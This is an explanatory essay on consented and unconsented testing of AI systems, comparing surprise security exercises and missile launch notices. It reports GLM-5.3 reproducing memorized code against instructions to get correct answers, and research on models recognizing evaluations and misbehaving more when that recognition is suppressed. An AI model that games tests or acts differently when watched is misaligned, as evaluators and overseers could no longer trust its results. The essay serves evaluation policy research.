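In China the government has much more control over disclosure. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, kept a public list of security flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found in other software. The company said the list contained only flaws that were already public. It later removed the list and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Beijing's rules also govern how outside researchers disclose vulnerabilities, so a tester in China may not be free to follow the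 usual 90-day disclosure routine.

### Prosecutors, copyright and a ready-made promise

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy states that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under federal hacking law. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must try to avoid harming anyone. The person must also use what they learn mainly to make things safer, so demanding money to keep quiet about a flaw doesn't qualify.

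The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also concerns security flaws. A system that leaks another customer's password clearly has one, but it is much less clear that a system that gives racist hiring advice does. Longpre and colleagues had to extend the department's definition to cover research on other unwanted behavior, so a tester shouldn't assume that prosecutors already read it that way.

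Copyright law poses a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. A 2023 petition requested an exemption to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt this kind of research from section 1201. The Copyright Office took the researchers' concerns seriously, but thought their difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account controls rather than the statute. An exemption wouldn't have reopened closed accounts. The decision didn't declare the research illegal, but it left researchers dependent on the companies for protection.

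HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programs for other businesses, offers companies wording for such protection in its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. The owner of an AI system promises good-faith researchers that it will waive any terms of service that would interfere with their work. It also promises not to sue or report them, even if they bypass its technical safeguards. If someone else takes legal action against them, the owner will, when asked, make known that they acted in good faith, as far as it has the information to do so.

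The statement's definition of good-faith research resembles the Justice Department's, but it includes any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which would easily cover racist hiring advice. Testers must also report their research to the owner while the program is active, so a tester who goes straight to a newspaper can't count on the protection. The statement has no appeals process for suspended accounts, which was a large part of what Longpre and colleagues wanted from a technical safe harbor.

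HackerOne also tries to keep out rivals posing as researchers by stating that copying a system to build a competing product may fall outside the definition of good faith. Developers have reason to want such a clause. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that US agencies accused Chinese companies in September of extracting capabilities from American models. The clause should hinder honest testers little. A researcher studying when a chatbot refuses requests might need a few thousand queries and will want to publish the results, while someone copying the model will normally want far more answers and has no interest in publishing. Some cases will be awkward, such as a safety researcher employed by a competitor, and HackerOne advises people to ask before doing anything that might not qualify.

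The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne says, "We are not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems". If the hospital with a chatbot for booking appointments adopted the statement, a researcher could try to make the chatbot cancel strangers' appointments without fear of a lawsuit from the hospital. But the statement wouldn't bind the model's developer or the company that rents out the servers, so the researcher would need a promise from each of them too.

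Developers have accepted only some of this. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, for instance, still required the company's prior authorization for jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules). In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues were still urging developers and policymakers to introduce safe harbors. They wanted to limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice, and to avoid leaving harmed people with nobody to sue.

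They also point out a weakness in testing without permission. Most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use, which rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor needs to see training records, interview staff and look inside the model, and can't do any of this by prompting the model from an ordinary account. Outsiders can show that a safeguard fails, but they usually can't show why, or whether the company knew.

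### Chinese models that anyone can download

Testing open-weight models largely avoids the problem of consent. The tester runs the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) on their own machines, so the test can't slow down the developer's servers or reach the developer's customer data.

The US government tests Chinese models this way through a center within NIST, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026, the center ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that it had set up the model correctly, the center first reproduced a score DeepSeek had published.

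CAISI (2026) then tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It had fixed the list in advance so that it couldn't choose benchmarks by their results. Two of the nine were not public, so their answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data.

CAISI combined the scores using a method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). That chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than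 ten times as high.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. The estimates differ partly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, the two models scored 44% and 60%. Either DeepSeek chose tests that favored its model or the public tests have become too familiar to be very informative, and both could easily be true.

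CAISI, a US government agency, is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese products. Anybody with enough hardware can repeat the public part of its work, but not the unpublished part, which DeepSeek has no way to check. CAISI did report, in DeepSeek's favor, that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than the one US model CAISI considered comparable.

CAISI's earlier study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, included a test of political censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A developer whose permission CAISI needed might well have asked it to leave that test out.

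Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly studied a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published the study on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and their estimate of its overall ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In each task, the model must turn a known weakness in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

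| Chinese model | Testers | One of the results | US comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | CAISI | Solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark | GPT-5 solved 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | CAISI | Scored 44% on the unpublished programming test | GPT-5.5 scored 78% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI | Got through 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, on average | The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps |

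For the Kimi K3 study, the institutes tested the closed US models with their safety filters switched off, so the comparison depended on access that the public doesn't have. Testing without consent works well for a publicly available model, but showing how far it lags behind the leading models may still require cooperation from their developers.

The latest US evaluation covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research institute Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates come from different tests, so neither group has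 necessarily made a mistake. If testing had required the developer's approval, there might have been only one estimate, and nobody would have known how much it depended on the choice of tests.

The private security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, using the official download. It asked the model to carry out 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A business that plans to give the model access to its network would want to know this, whether or not Z.ai wanted it known. Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked for comment.

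Governments can also use such results against the developer. In November, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cited NIST's finding about GLM-5.3 to show how dangerous Chinese models are becoming. Its first set of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The finding may still be correct, but a Chinese developer has good reason to want to see the evidence before publication. Brundage and colleagues think audited companies should get a structured chance to correct factual errors, without being able to influence the conclusions. The US center could offer DeepSeek or Z.ai the same chance by sending them a draft a week early. This would be a small burden on the center, and the developer still couldn't stop the test.

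### The European Commission's power to demand access

Closed models are harder to test because the developer has to give the tester access. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, lets the European Commission require access to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

The Commission's AI Office must meet certain conditions before it can test a model. To check whether a developer is obeying the act, it must first request documents and information under Article 91, and it can evaluate the model only if these are insufficient. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. It may also hold a structured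 dialogue with the developer about its own tests and safeguards, which might make an outside test unnecessary.

If the Commission goes ahead, it sends the developer a request for access. The request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask for access through the model's API or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

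The developer therefore gets fairly detailed notice but has no right to refuse. Because it has time to prepare, this power is better suited to finding flaws that a company can't quickly hide than to observing how the company normally behaves. Independent researchers can't use Article 92. If they find a worrying result through an ordinary account, the best they can do is send it to the scientific panel and hope that the panel issues a warning.

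## The case for surprise tests that only a few insiders know about

If a bank's security staff know that testers will attack next week, they will probably read every alert that week. The bank then learns how they perform when they expect an attack, but real attacks come without warning. Supporters of surprise tests therefore want the bank's management to consent without telling the staff who monitor the network. The testers still have permission and agreed limits, and the staff behave as they would on any other day.

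Surprise matters more when a test measures how staff react than when it only looks for flaws. Warning staff about a test doesn't fix a weak password unless somebody changes it, but it does make them more likely to notice a stranger using that password at 2 a.m. An owner who only wants a list of flaws can therefore warn everybody, but one who also wants to know how the night shift would react can't tell them about the test.

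### A year-long test of a European bank

The European Union requires its largest banks to undergo surprise tests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act mandates a "threat-led" test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Testers attack the bank's live systems using the methods of groups that might really target it. The procedure comes from TIBER-EU, guidelines from the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB (2025) tells the banks it supervises that the law takes precedence where it differs from the guidelines.

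The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed legal rules and gives the reason for secrecy. Security staff who knew about a test would probably be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions", which would alter the result.

A test starts when the regulator notifies the bank. The bank picks someone to lead the control team, and within three months it must send the regulator a plan, contact details and a code name for the test. The leader then recruits a few experts on the bank's computers and business. The team usually includes a senior executive, such as the chief information officer, who can make decisions the others can't. If a supplier runs some of the systems, a few of its staff may join. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the team as small as possible. It also recommends confidentiality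 agreements, partly because members may find it hard to do their normal jobs without making colleagues suspicious.

The regulator knows almost as much as the control team. It assigns a test manager and at least one deputy, who approve the control team's members, the parts of the bank that the testers will attack, and the attack plan. During the attack, they receive a report at least once a week. The Commission strongly encourages regulators not to let these officials supervise the same bank while the test runs. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the test manager can refuse to recognize a test if someone compromises its secrecy.

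Before the attack, an outside intelligence firm spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. The control team's leader then chooses at least three of the attack scenarios the firm proposes. The attack must last at least 12 weeks, which gives the testers time to move slowly, as a patient intruder would. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.

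The defenders learn about the test when the attack phase ends. The testers then have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders must write their own, and both sides must review the attack together. An analyst can then learn, for example, that an odd login she dismissed was the testers' first step into the payments system.

| Phase | Expected length | Hours per week for the control team's leader | What the defenders know |
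|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 24 weeks | 4–8 | Nothing |
| Intelligence gathering | 4–6 weeks | 8–16 | Nothing |
| Attack | 14–15 weeks | 10–30 | Nothing, unless they work it out |
| Review | 18 weeks | 8–12 | That a test took place, and how it went |

The ECB's estimates add up to at least 60 weeks, which is too long for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months. The developer could still use a control team for a shorter test. For example, two executives could hire testers to attack its chatbot without telling the staff who look for abuse.

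### From the first alarm to "ours" or "not ours"

Suppose that in the seventh week of the attack, an analyst at the bank sees a payments server sending data to an unfamiliar website. The control team might handle the alarm like this:

1. The analyst treats it as a real attack and opens an incident. She doesn't ask whether it's a test, because she has no reason to think one is under way.
2. The control team hears about the incident. The ECB wants at least one member in a position to learn of anything the defenders detect. The testers must also watch the defenders and tell the control team if they seem to have noticed something.
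3. The leader compares the alert with the testers' log, checking the time, the server, the account and the website's address. A rough match isn't good enough, since a real thief could be using the server next to the one the testers are on.
4. If the details match, the answer is "ours". The leader normally doesn't tell the analyst, because her response is part of what the bank wants to test. The ECB wants the control team to step in only if the response would do unwanted harm to the business or involve outsiders who shouldn't be involved. If the staff are about to shut down critical servers or call the police, the leader pauses the test and tells them as little as possible.
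5. If the details don't match, the leader asks the testers whether they did something they forgot to log. If they didn't, the answer is "not ours". The defenders carry on, and the testers should stop so that their own traffic doesn't confuse the investigation.
6. If nobody can be sure, the bank should treat the activity as a real attack. Wrongly answering "not ours" wastes a night's work, but wrongly answering "ours" could leave a thief in the payments system.

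The third step depends on the testers keeping good records. If an AI agent makes thousands of attempts an hour, nobody will remember them all, so the agent needs to log them automatically, somewhere it can't change the log.

When a defender works out that the attack is a test, the control team must propose a way to keep the test secret from everyone else, and the regulator's test manager must approve it. The European Commission allows the control team to tell that defender about the test if the test manager agrees.

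### Eligible Receiver 97

The best-known surprise test of this kind took place in June 1997, when 25 officials of the US National Security Agency (NSA) attacked the Defense Department's computer networks. Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, writes that the agency's director needed a year to get permission. A presidential directive allowed such tests with the defense secretary's written consent, which William Perry gave. Lawyers restricted the testers to equipment and software that anyone could buy.

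Within the NSA, only the testers, the most senior officials and the agency's lawyer, Richard Marshall, knew about the exercise. Marshall had to approve every step. Someone on the security staff noticed that he was coming in at odd hours and using an encrypted phone more than usual, and the agency began investigating him for espionage. A senior official told one security officer the truth and ordered him to pretend to continue the investigation until the exercise was over.

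The organizers had set aside two weeks, but the testers got through the department's entire network in four days. On the first day they broke into the center that would transmit the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, or one like "12345". The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate was harder to get into, until a tester phoned, said he was from the IT department, and got the password by asking for it. Only one person in the department responded effectively, a technical officer with the Marines in the Pacific who saw something odd on a server and took it offline. The testers also found real intruders and traced them to French internet addresses.

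Supporters of surprise tests can reasonably cite the phone call, since someone who had just heard about a test would probably have been more suspicious. The missing passwords are weaker evidence, because an announced test would also have found them unless somebody had added passwords first. There was also no comparison group of defenders who expected the attack, so nobody can say how much better they would have done.

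According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff message *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation for No-Notice Interoperability Exercise* (1997), which mentions the exercise by name, the Joint Staff set up a crisis team on June 9 to cover the exercise around the clock. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) counts the team among the defenders, so some of them apparently knew from the first day that the crisis wasn't real.

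The test disrupted the work of people who didn't know about it. In most places the testers only left a marker to show they had been there, but in some they deleted files, reformatted hard drives and altered messages. One officer wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control", in an email that the testers intercepted. Briefing slides in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list the restoration of systems as still under way after the exercise. Perry's consent made the attack legal, but it didn't restore the time people lost.

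Martelle credits the exercise with leading the department to set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998. But outsiders can't check much of the story, because censors have blacked out most of the slides. The two testers who have pushed hardest for the release of more documents are not neutral witnesses, because they want the exercise to serve as a case study of how vulnerable US networks are.

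### Five months inside a federal agency

Much more detail is public about SILENTSHIELD, a type of test that CISA runs on US federal agencies. One was the 2023 test in which CISA's team crossed into a partner organization's network. A few trusted insiders at the agency served as contacts, and its defenders did not know about the test.

For the first five months, the testers behaved like hackers working for a foreign state. They got in through a web server that the agency hadn't updated and, separately, by sending staff fake emails. They found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive, and some of the passwords were more than eight years old. After reaching their main goals, they switched to a wider and often cruder range of tools to see whether anyone would react. A bug caused one of their programs to send out eight gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the agency's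 tools didn't flag it.

By the time the testers revealed themselves to the agency's security center, it had never asked whether any suspicious activity was theirs. CISA says the defenders failed to detect the team throughout these five months, but it also reports that security software caught several of the testers' programs, including the first one they sent by email. Staff didn't always check the software's alerts. System administrators also spent weeks looking into strange behavior on their servers but never told the security center. The testers saw them investigating and moved their tools.

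This supports surprise testing better than the weak passwords do. If the security center had expected a test, somebody there would probably have read the alerts and asked the administrators whether they had seen anything odd. The test would then have missed the agency's most important problem, which was that people noticed things and didn't tell each other.

Even without notice, defenders can get used to a particular tester's methods. CISA found that the agency's defenders were used to catching the agency's own testers. The new team used different methods and evaded nearly all of the defenders' detection rules. An owner that hires the same firm every year may have this problem even if it keeps the date secret.

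The defenders improved in the three months after they learned about the testers. They responded faster to familiar methods and detected some they had missed before. But CISA was also meeting with them every week to help, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the notice. To measure that, someone would have to warn some similar teams and not others, then attack them all in the same way.

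The testers could keep the test secret and still report urgent dangers. After breaking into the web server, they promptly told their contacts that it needed an update, but the agency took more than two weeks to install it. About two weeks after the break-in, somebody published ready-made code for attacking the same flaw, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited it. The contacts could have pushed for the update sooner without saying how they knew it was needed.

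### The Democratic Party's false alarm

A surprise test can cause alarm when the insiders who know about it work for the wrong organization. In 2018, a fake login page alarmed the Democratic National Committee (DNC), but the insiders who knew it was a test worked for the Michigan Democratic Party. Its chairman, Brandon Dillon, later called the episode a "misstep", according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says 'Hacking Attempt' Was Just a Phishing Test*. Barry Goodman, an influential DNC member from Michigan, said that he and other prominent Democrats in the state hadn't heard about the test.

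The DNC learned of the phishing page early on a Tuesday morning. On Wednesday it announced an attempted hack, and late that night it said the attempt had been an unauthorized test (Good, 2018, *DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database an unauthorized phishing 'test'*).

In the meantime, the DNC had locked every voter database account unused for more than 90 days. VICE's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves while trying not to get hacked again* reports that the DNC didn't tell the state parties first. Some volunteers couldn't log in to knock on doors or call voters, less than three months before the midterm elections. The head of Louisiana's party complained that this created a lot of work for people on the ground, and a DNC official apologized.

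Michigan didn't learn much in return. The hosting company suspended the account after the login page went online but before anyone had tried to lure people to it, so nobody found out how many would have typed in their passwords. The DNC did learn something about its own response, and several party officials said its speed reassured them.

If one or two insiders at the DNC had known about the test, the DNC could still have learned the same things from what a supporter of surprise tests might call an unusually realistic drill. The insiders could have let the staff find the page and get it taken down, then stopped them before they called the FBI or locked out volunteers. The false alarm is a good argument against telling nobody at the organization that owns the system, but a weak one against keeping the test secret from the rest of the staff. The DNC itself responded by promising new rules for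 state parties' tests rather than an end to them.

### Warned developers and models that notice tests

Tests of AI models can go wrong in a similar way if the developer knows about them in advance. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The model reached second place, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it wasn't the one people could download. When the site tested the downloadable version, that version ranked below several competitors' models that were months older. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the submitted version was experimental, but the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer.

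Meta supplied the model itself, so it didn't need to know when the test would take place. Testers can prevent this kind of substitution by downloading the public version or using an ordinary account that the developer doesn't know is theirs.

None of this helps if the model itself can tell that it's taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. A model's score was how often it gave a randomly chosen test a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

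There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test, though being able to recognize one when asked doesn't mean they will. In September 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognizing tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Anthropic was studying its own model, few outsiders could have run the experiment, and changing a model's internals can have other effects. The finding still gives testers a reason to doubt a good result if the model seems to have noticed the test.

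Telling fewer people can't solve this problem, because the model gets its clues from the test itself, such as a made-up company with four employees or a password in the first file it opens. Testers have to make the material more realistic, perhaps by using real conversations with the private details removed. In a white paper that CNAS summarizes, experts want something similar for military AI, with test data from conditions as close as possible to those in which the system will operate. A live system is the most realistic place to test a model, but its mistakes there can affect real people.

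### Who can say "ours" to a rival

In each successful surprise test, somebody had authority over both the attackers and the defenders. At a European bank, management has that authority and the regulator watches. Perry had it over the Pentagon's networks, but he didn't run the power grids and emergency phone lines of the eight cities in the scenario, and the exercise attacked those only on paper. A law gives CISA its authority over federal networks.

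Nobody has this kind of authority over two rival states. If the United States wanted to test a Chinese military AI system by surprise, the control team would need a Chinese member who knew about the attack and let it continue. China would probably call that person a traitor. If the member told the defenders instead, the test would no longer be a surprise. An American official could phone Beijing after the alarm and say the attack was a test, but the Chinese government would have only the attacker's word for it.

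The experts in the CNAS summary suggest that governments consider what role the United Nations should play in setting standards for military AI. Even if the United Nations set those standards, it couldn't order an army to leave an intruder alone. Two rivals could set up a joint control team for a system that neither minded exposing, but they would leave out the systems that worry them most. A general who orders a snap exercise can tell the troops afterwards that it was only a drill, but a neighboring country has to decide for itself whether to believe that.

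## The case for states announcing tests to each other

Rival states are unlikely to set up a joint control team, so some people want them to announce certain AI tests to each other instead, as a country can do with missile tests. A country can tell its neighbor about a test launch the day before. The neighbor doesn't have to give permission, and usually couldn't stop the launch, but if its radar crews see a missile rise from the announced place at about the announced time, they have good reason to think it isn't an attack.

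Missile crews need the warning because they have little time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, a missile from a nearby submarine takes less, and for the first few minutes a test looks much like an attack. Someone has to decide within those minutes whether to wake the president. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1988 to announce their launches, and the White House said the aim was to reduce the risk of "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" (Reagan Library, 1988).

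An attacker could send a false notice of a missile test but would gain little by it. The victim would have its best sensors trained on the launch site at the right time and could soon tell from the missile's course whether it was heading for the announced area of ocean.

### How a launch notice works

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce only those missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2023). Their 1988 agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction.

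The text published by the Federation of American Scientists requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a launch from a submarine, the sender gives only a general area of ocean, so the notice doesn't reveal exactly where the submarine is. The notice is valid for four days, so the United States doesn't have to send another if bad weather delays a launch from Monday to Thursday.

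The two countries send the notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which they agreed to set up in 1987. Translators and experts staff the centers, which also exchange notices under other arms agreements. A message from the other side is therefore routine, and the staff don't have to wonder whether it is genuine.

In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a 2026 study for the research institute Pacific Forum, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues found no reported disruption of these notices since 1988. The two countries apparently still send them, even though their last treaty limiting nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. This is impressive if true, but governments keep most of the records confidential. The study's evidence of recent compliance is partly that neither side has accused the other of breaking the agreement.

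The Hague Code of Conduct, which dates from 2002, extends advance notice of launches to about 150 states. It is voluntary and covers rockets that launch satellites as well as ballistic missiles. According to the text reproduced by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, a notice should give the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Austria runs the contact point that makes the notices available to every member, so even countries without missiles or early-warning radar can learn about launches. VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026) lists this among the benefits of joining.

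Members haven't always kept their promises. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, complaining that the United States and others weren't sending theirs. Two years later, the United States agreed to start, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Some other pairs of rivals have their own agreements.

| Agreement | Minimum notice | Period for the launch | Some of what it leaves out |
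|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | 24 hours | 4 days | Shorter-range missiles launched from land |
| Hague Code, 2002 | None stated | Whatever the notice says | Cruise missiles and drones |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | 3 days | 5 days | Cruise missiles |
| Russia–China, 2009 | 24 hours | 14 days | Missiles fired away from the other country, and up to two other launches a year |

The exemption for two launches a year shows that Russia and China, though on good terms, each still wanted to be able to test a missile without telling the other.

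A notice also doesn't mean a launch is harmless. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice helped Washington see that the missile wasn't the start of an attack on America, but it didn't make anyone in Dnipro safer.

### Exercises, including those that surprise the troops

An army that gathers thousands of soldiers near a border may be training or preparing to invade. In the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, 56 states from North America, Europe and Central Asia agreed to announce large land exercises to all the others in writing at least 42 days ahead. The rule applies to exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, among other thresholds. The notice gives the purpose, dates, area and forces involved. If at least 13,000 troops take part, the state normally has to invite foreign observers.

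Exercises that surprise the troops themselves are an exception. A general can't test how fast a brigade gets moving if the troops have had six weeks' notice, so the state only has to announce such an exercise when it begins. It has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

Russia has shown how a state can abuse this exception. In February 2014, it ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia while its forces were seizing Crimea. States can also avoid observers by underreporting troop numbers. For its 2017 Zapad exercise with Belarus, Russia declared about 12,700 troops, just below the threshold for requiring observers, but Western governments believed the true number was much higher.

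In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union made a more modest promise, that each would announce one major exercise involving heavy bombers every year, at least 14 days ahead, according to Nonpro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990). Alberque and colleagues say the agreement is still in force. Supporters of such notices often cite Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for an attack.

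### Rules for ships that meet by chance

Warships that meet by chance at sea can't give each other a day's notice. In the 1960s Soviet ships pushed against American ones and shone lights at their bridges to blind the crews, and the US Navy behaved badly too. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed off Norway while flying dangerously low around the aircraft carrier USS Essex.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after less than eight months of talks between their navies. It prohibits specific dangerous behavior and provides signals for ships to explain what they are doing. The navies report incidents directly to each other and meet every year to discuss them. Alberque and colleagues suggest that the agreement may have lasted because sailors run it, which partly protects it from political quarrels.

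The agreement does require each side to warn sailors and pilots three to five days before planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, giving the area and times to avoid. Neither side has to say that the danger is a missile.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less serious, but didn't end them. Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones in the 1980s. China has refused a similar agreement with the United States, arguing that it would imply hostility like that between the Cold War superpowers.

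Drones have also exposed a gap in the rules. On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then hit it, and the drone was lost. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) says these maneuvers would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew, and calls for the United States and China to extend their own safety rules to uncrewed ships and aircraft. This might prevent accidents, but a pilot who wants to harass a drone can ignore the rules.

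### A Norwegian rocket and a lost message

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage rocket climbed more than 1,400 kilometers, much higher than the rockets Russian radar crews were used to seeing from there.

Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks before. The message reached the Russian government, but nobody passed it on to the crews of the early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, near Murmansk. They saw something that looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could look like the start of a war, because Russian officers had long feared that an attack would begin with one nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind their radars.

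The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Aides brought him the briefcase from which he could authorize a nuclear strike, and he said the next day that he had used it for the first time. He and his commanders followed the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it wasn't heading for Russia. It fell near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after the launch. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to firing missiles, and some suspect Yeltsin exaggerated the danger.

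Norway's notice failed because it never reached the radar operators. The 1988 agreement didn't apply, since Norway wasn't a party to it and the rocket wasn't a weapon. The notice therefore didn't go through the risk reduction centers, whose staff handle such notices every day.

The United States and Russia later tried to make such a mistake less likely. In 2000 they agreed to open a center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from both countries' early-warning systems around the clock. A Russian officer who saw a strange rocket could have asked the American at the next desk about it. The center never opened. The two governments argued about funding, taxes and who would be liable for accidents, and Russia's anger about American missile defenses made agreement harder.

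### China's notice in 2024

On September 25, 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. China said it had notified "relevant countries" beforehand, which according to reports included the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had notified it.

No agreement with the United States required China to give this notice. Alberque and colleagues think China probably wanted to avoid criticism from its neighbors after such an unusual launch. China regularly warns pilots and sailors about danger areas before other missile tests, and they consider these warnings effectively launch notices. That seems a little generous, because a warning that doesn't mention a missile test can't reassure a radar crew as much as one that does.

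When a group of states called for at least 24 hours' notice of all missile launches, China's ambassador rejected their statement as "political", according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. He said that China's voluntary notices didn't oblige it to send more. China may fear that American intelligence would learn from regular notices when to watch. It also seems to worry that safer encounters would encourage the United States to take more risks near the Chinese coast.

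Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements between two countries last longest, provided that both fear the same accident. Broader schemes usually fail, as the center in Moscow did. Alberque and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to build on the 2024 notice with a formal agreement on launches. Britain's government paid for the study, and several of the proposals give Britain a leading role, but the main conclusion fits the history well. The study also lists what both sides need for an agreement to last, including a preference for predictability over secrecy, but states that probe each other's software usually prefer secrecy.

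### Why probing software isn't like launching a missile

Satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engine, so a rival with good sensors will see a launch with or without a notice. The notice explains something the rival would have seen anyway, so it gives away little. By contrast, the rival may never detect a careful probe of its AI system. If the prober announced it, the rival would know where to look for the weakness and could fix it. The United States may learn a lot from a Chinese missile test it knew about in advance, but the missile still works afterwards, whereas a prober can no longer use a weakness that the rival has fixed.

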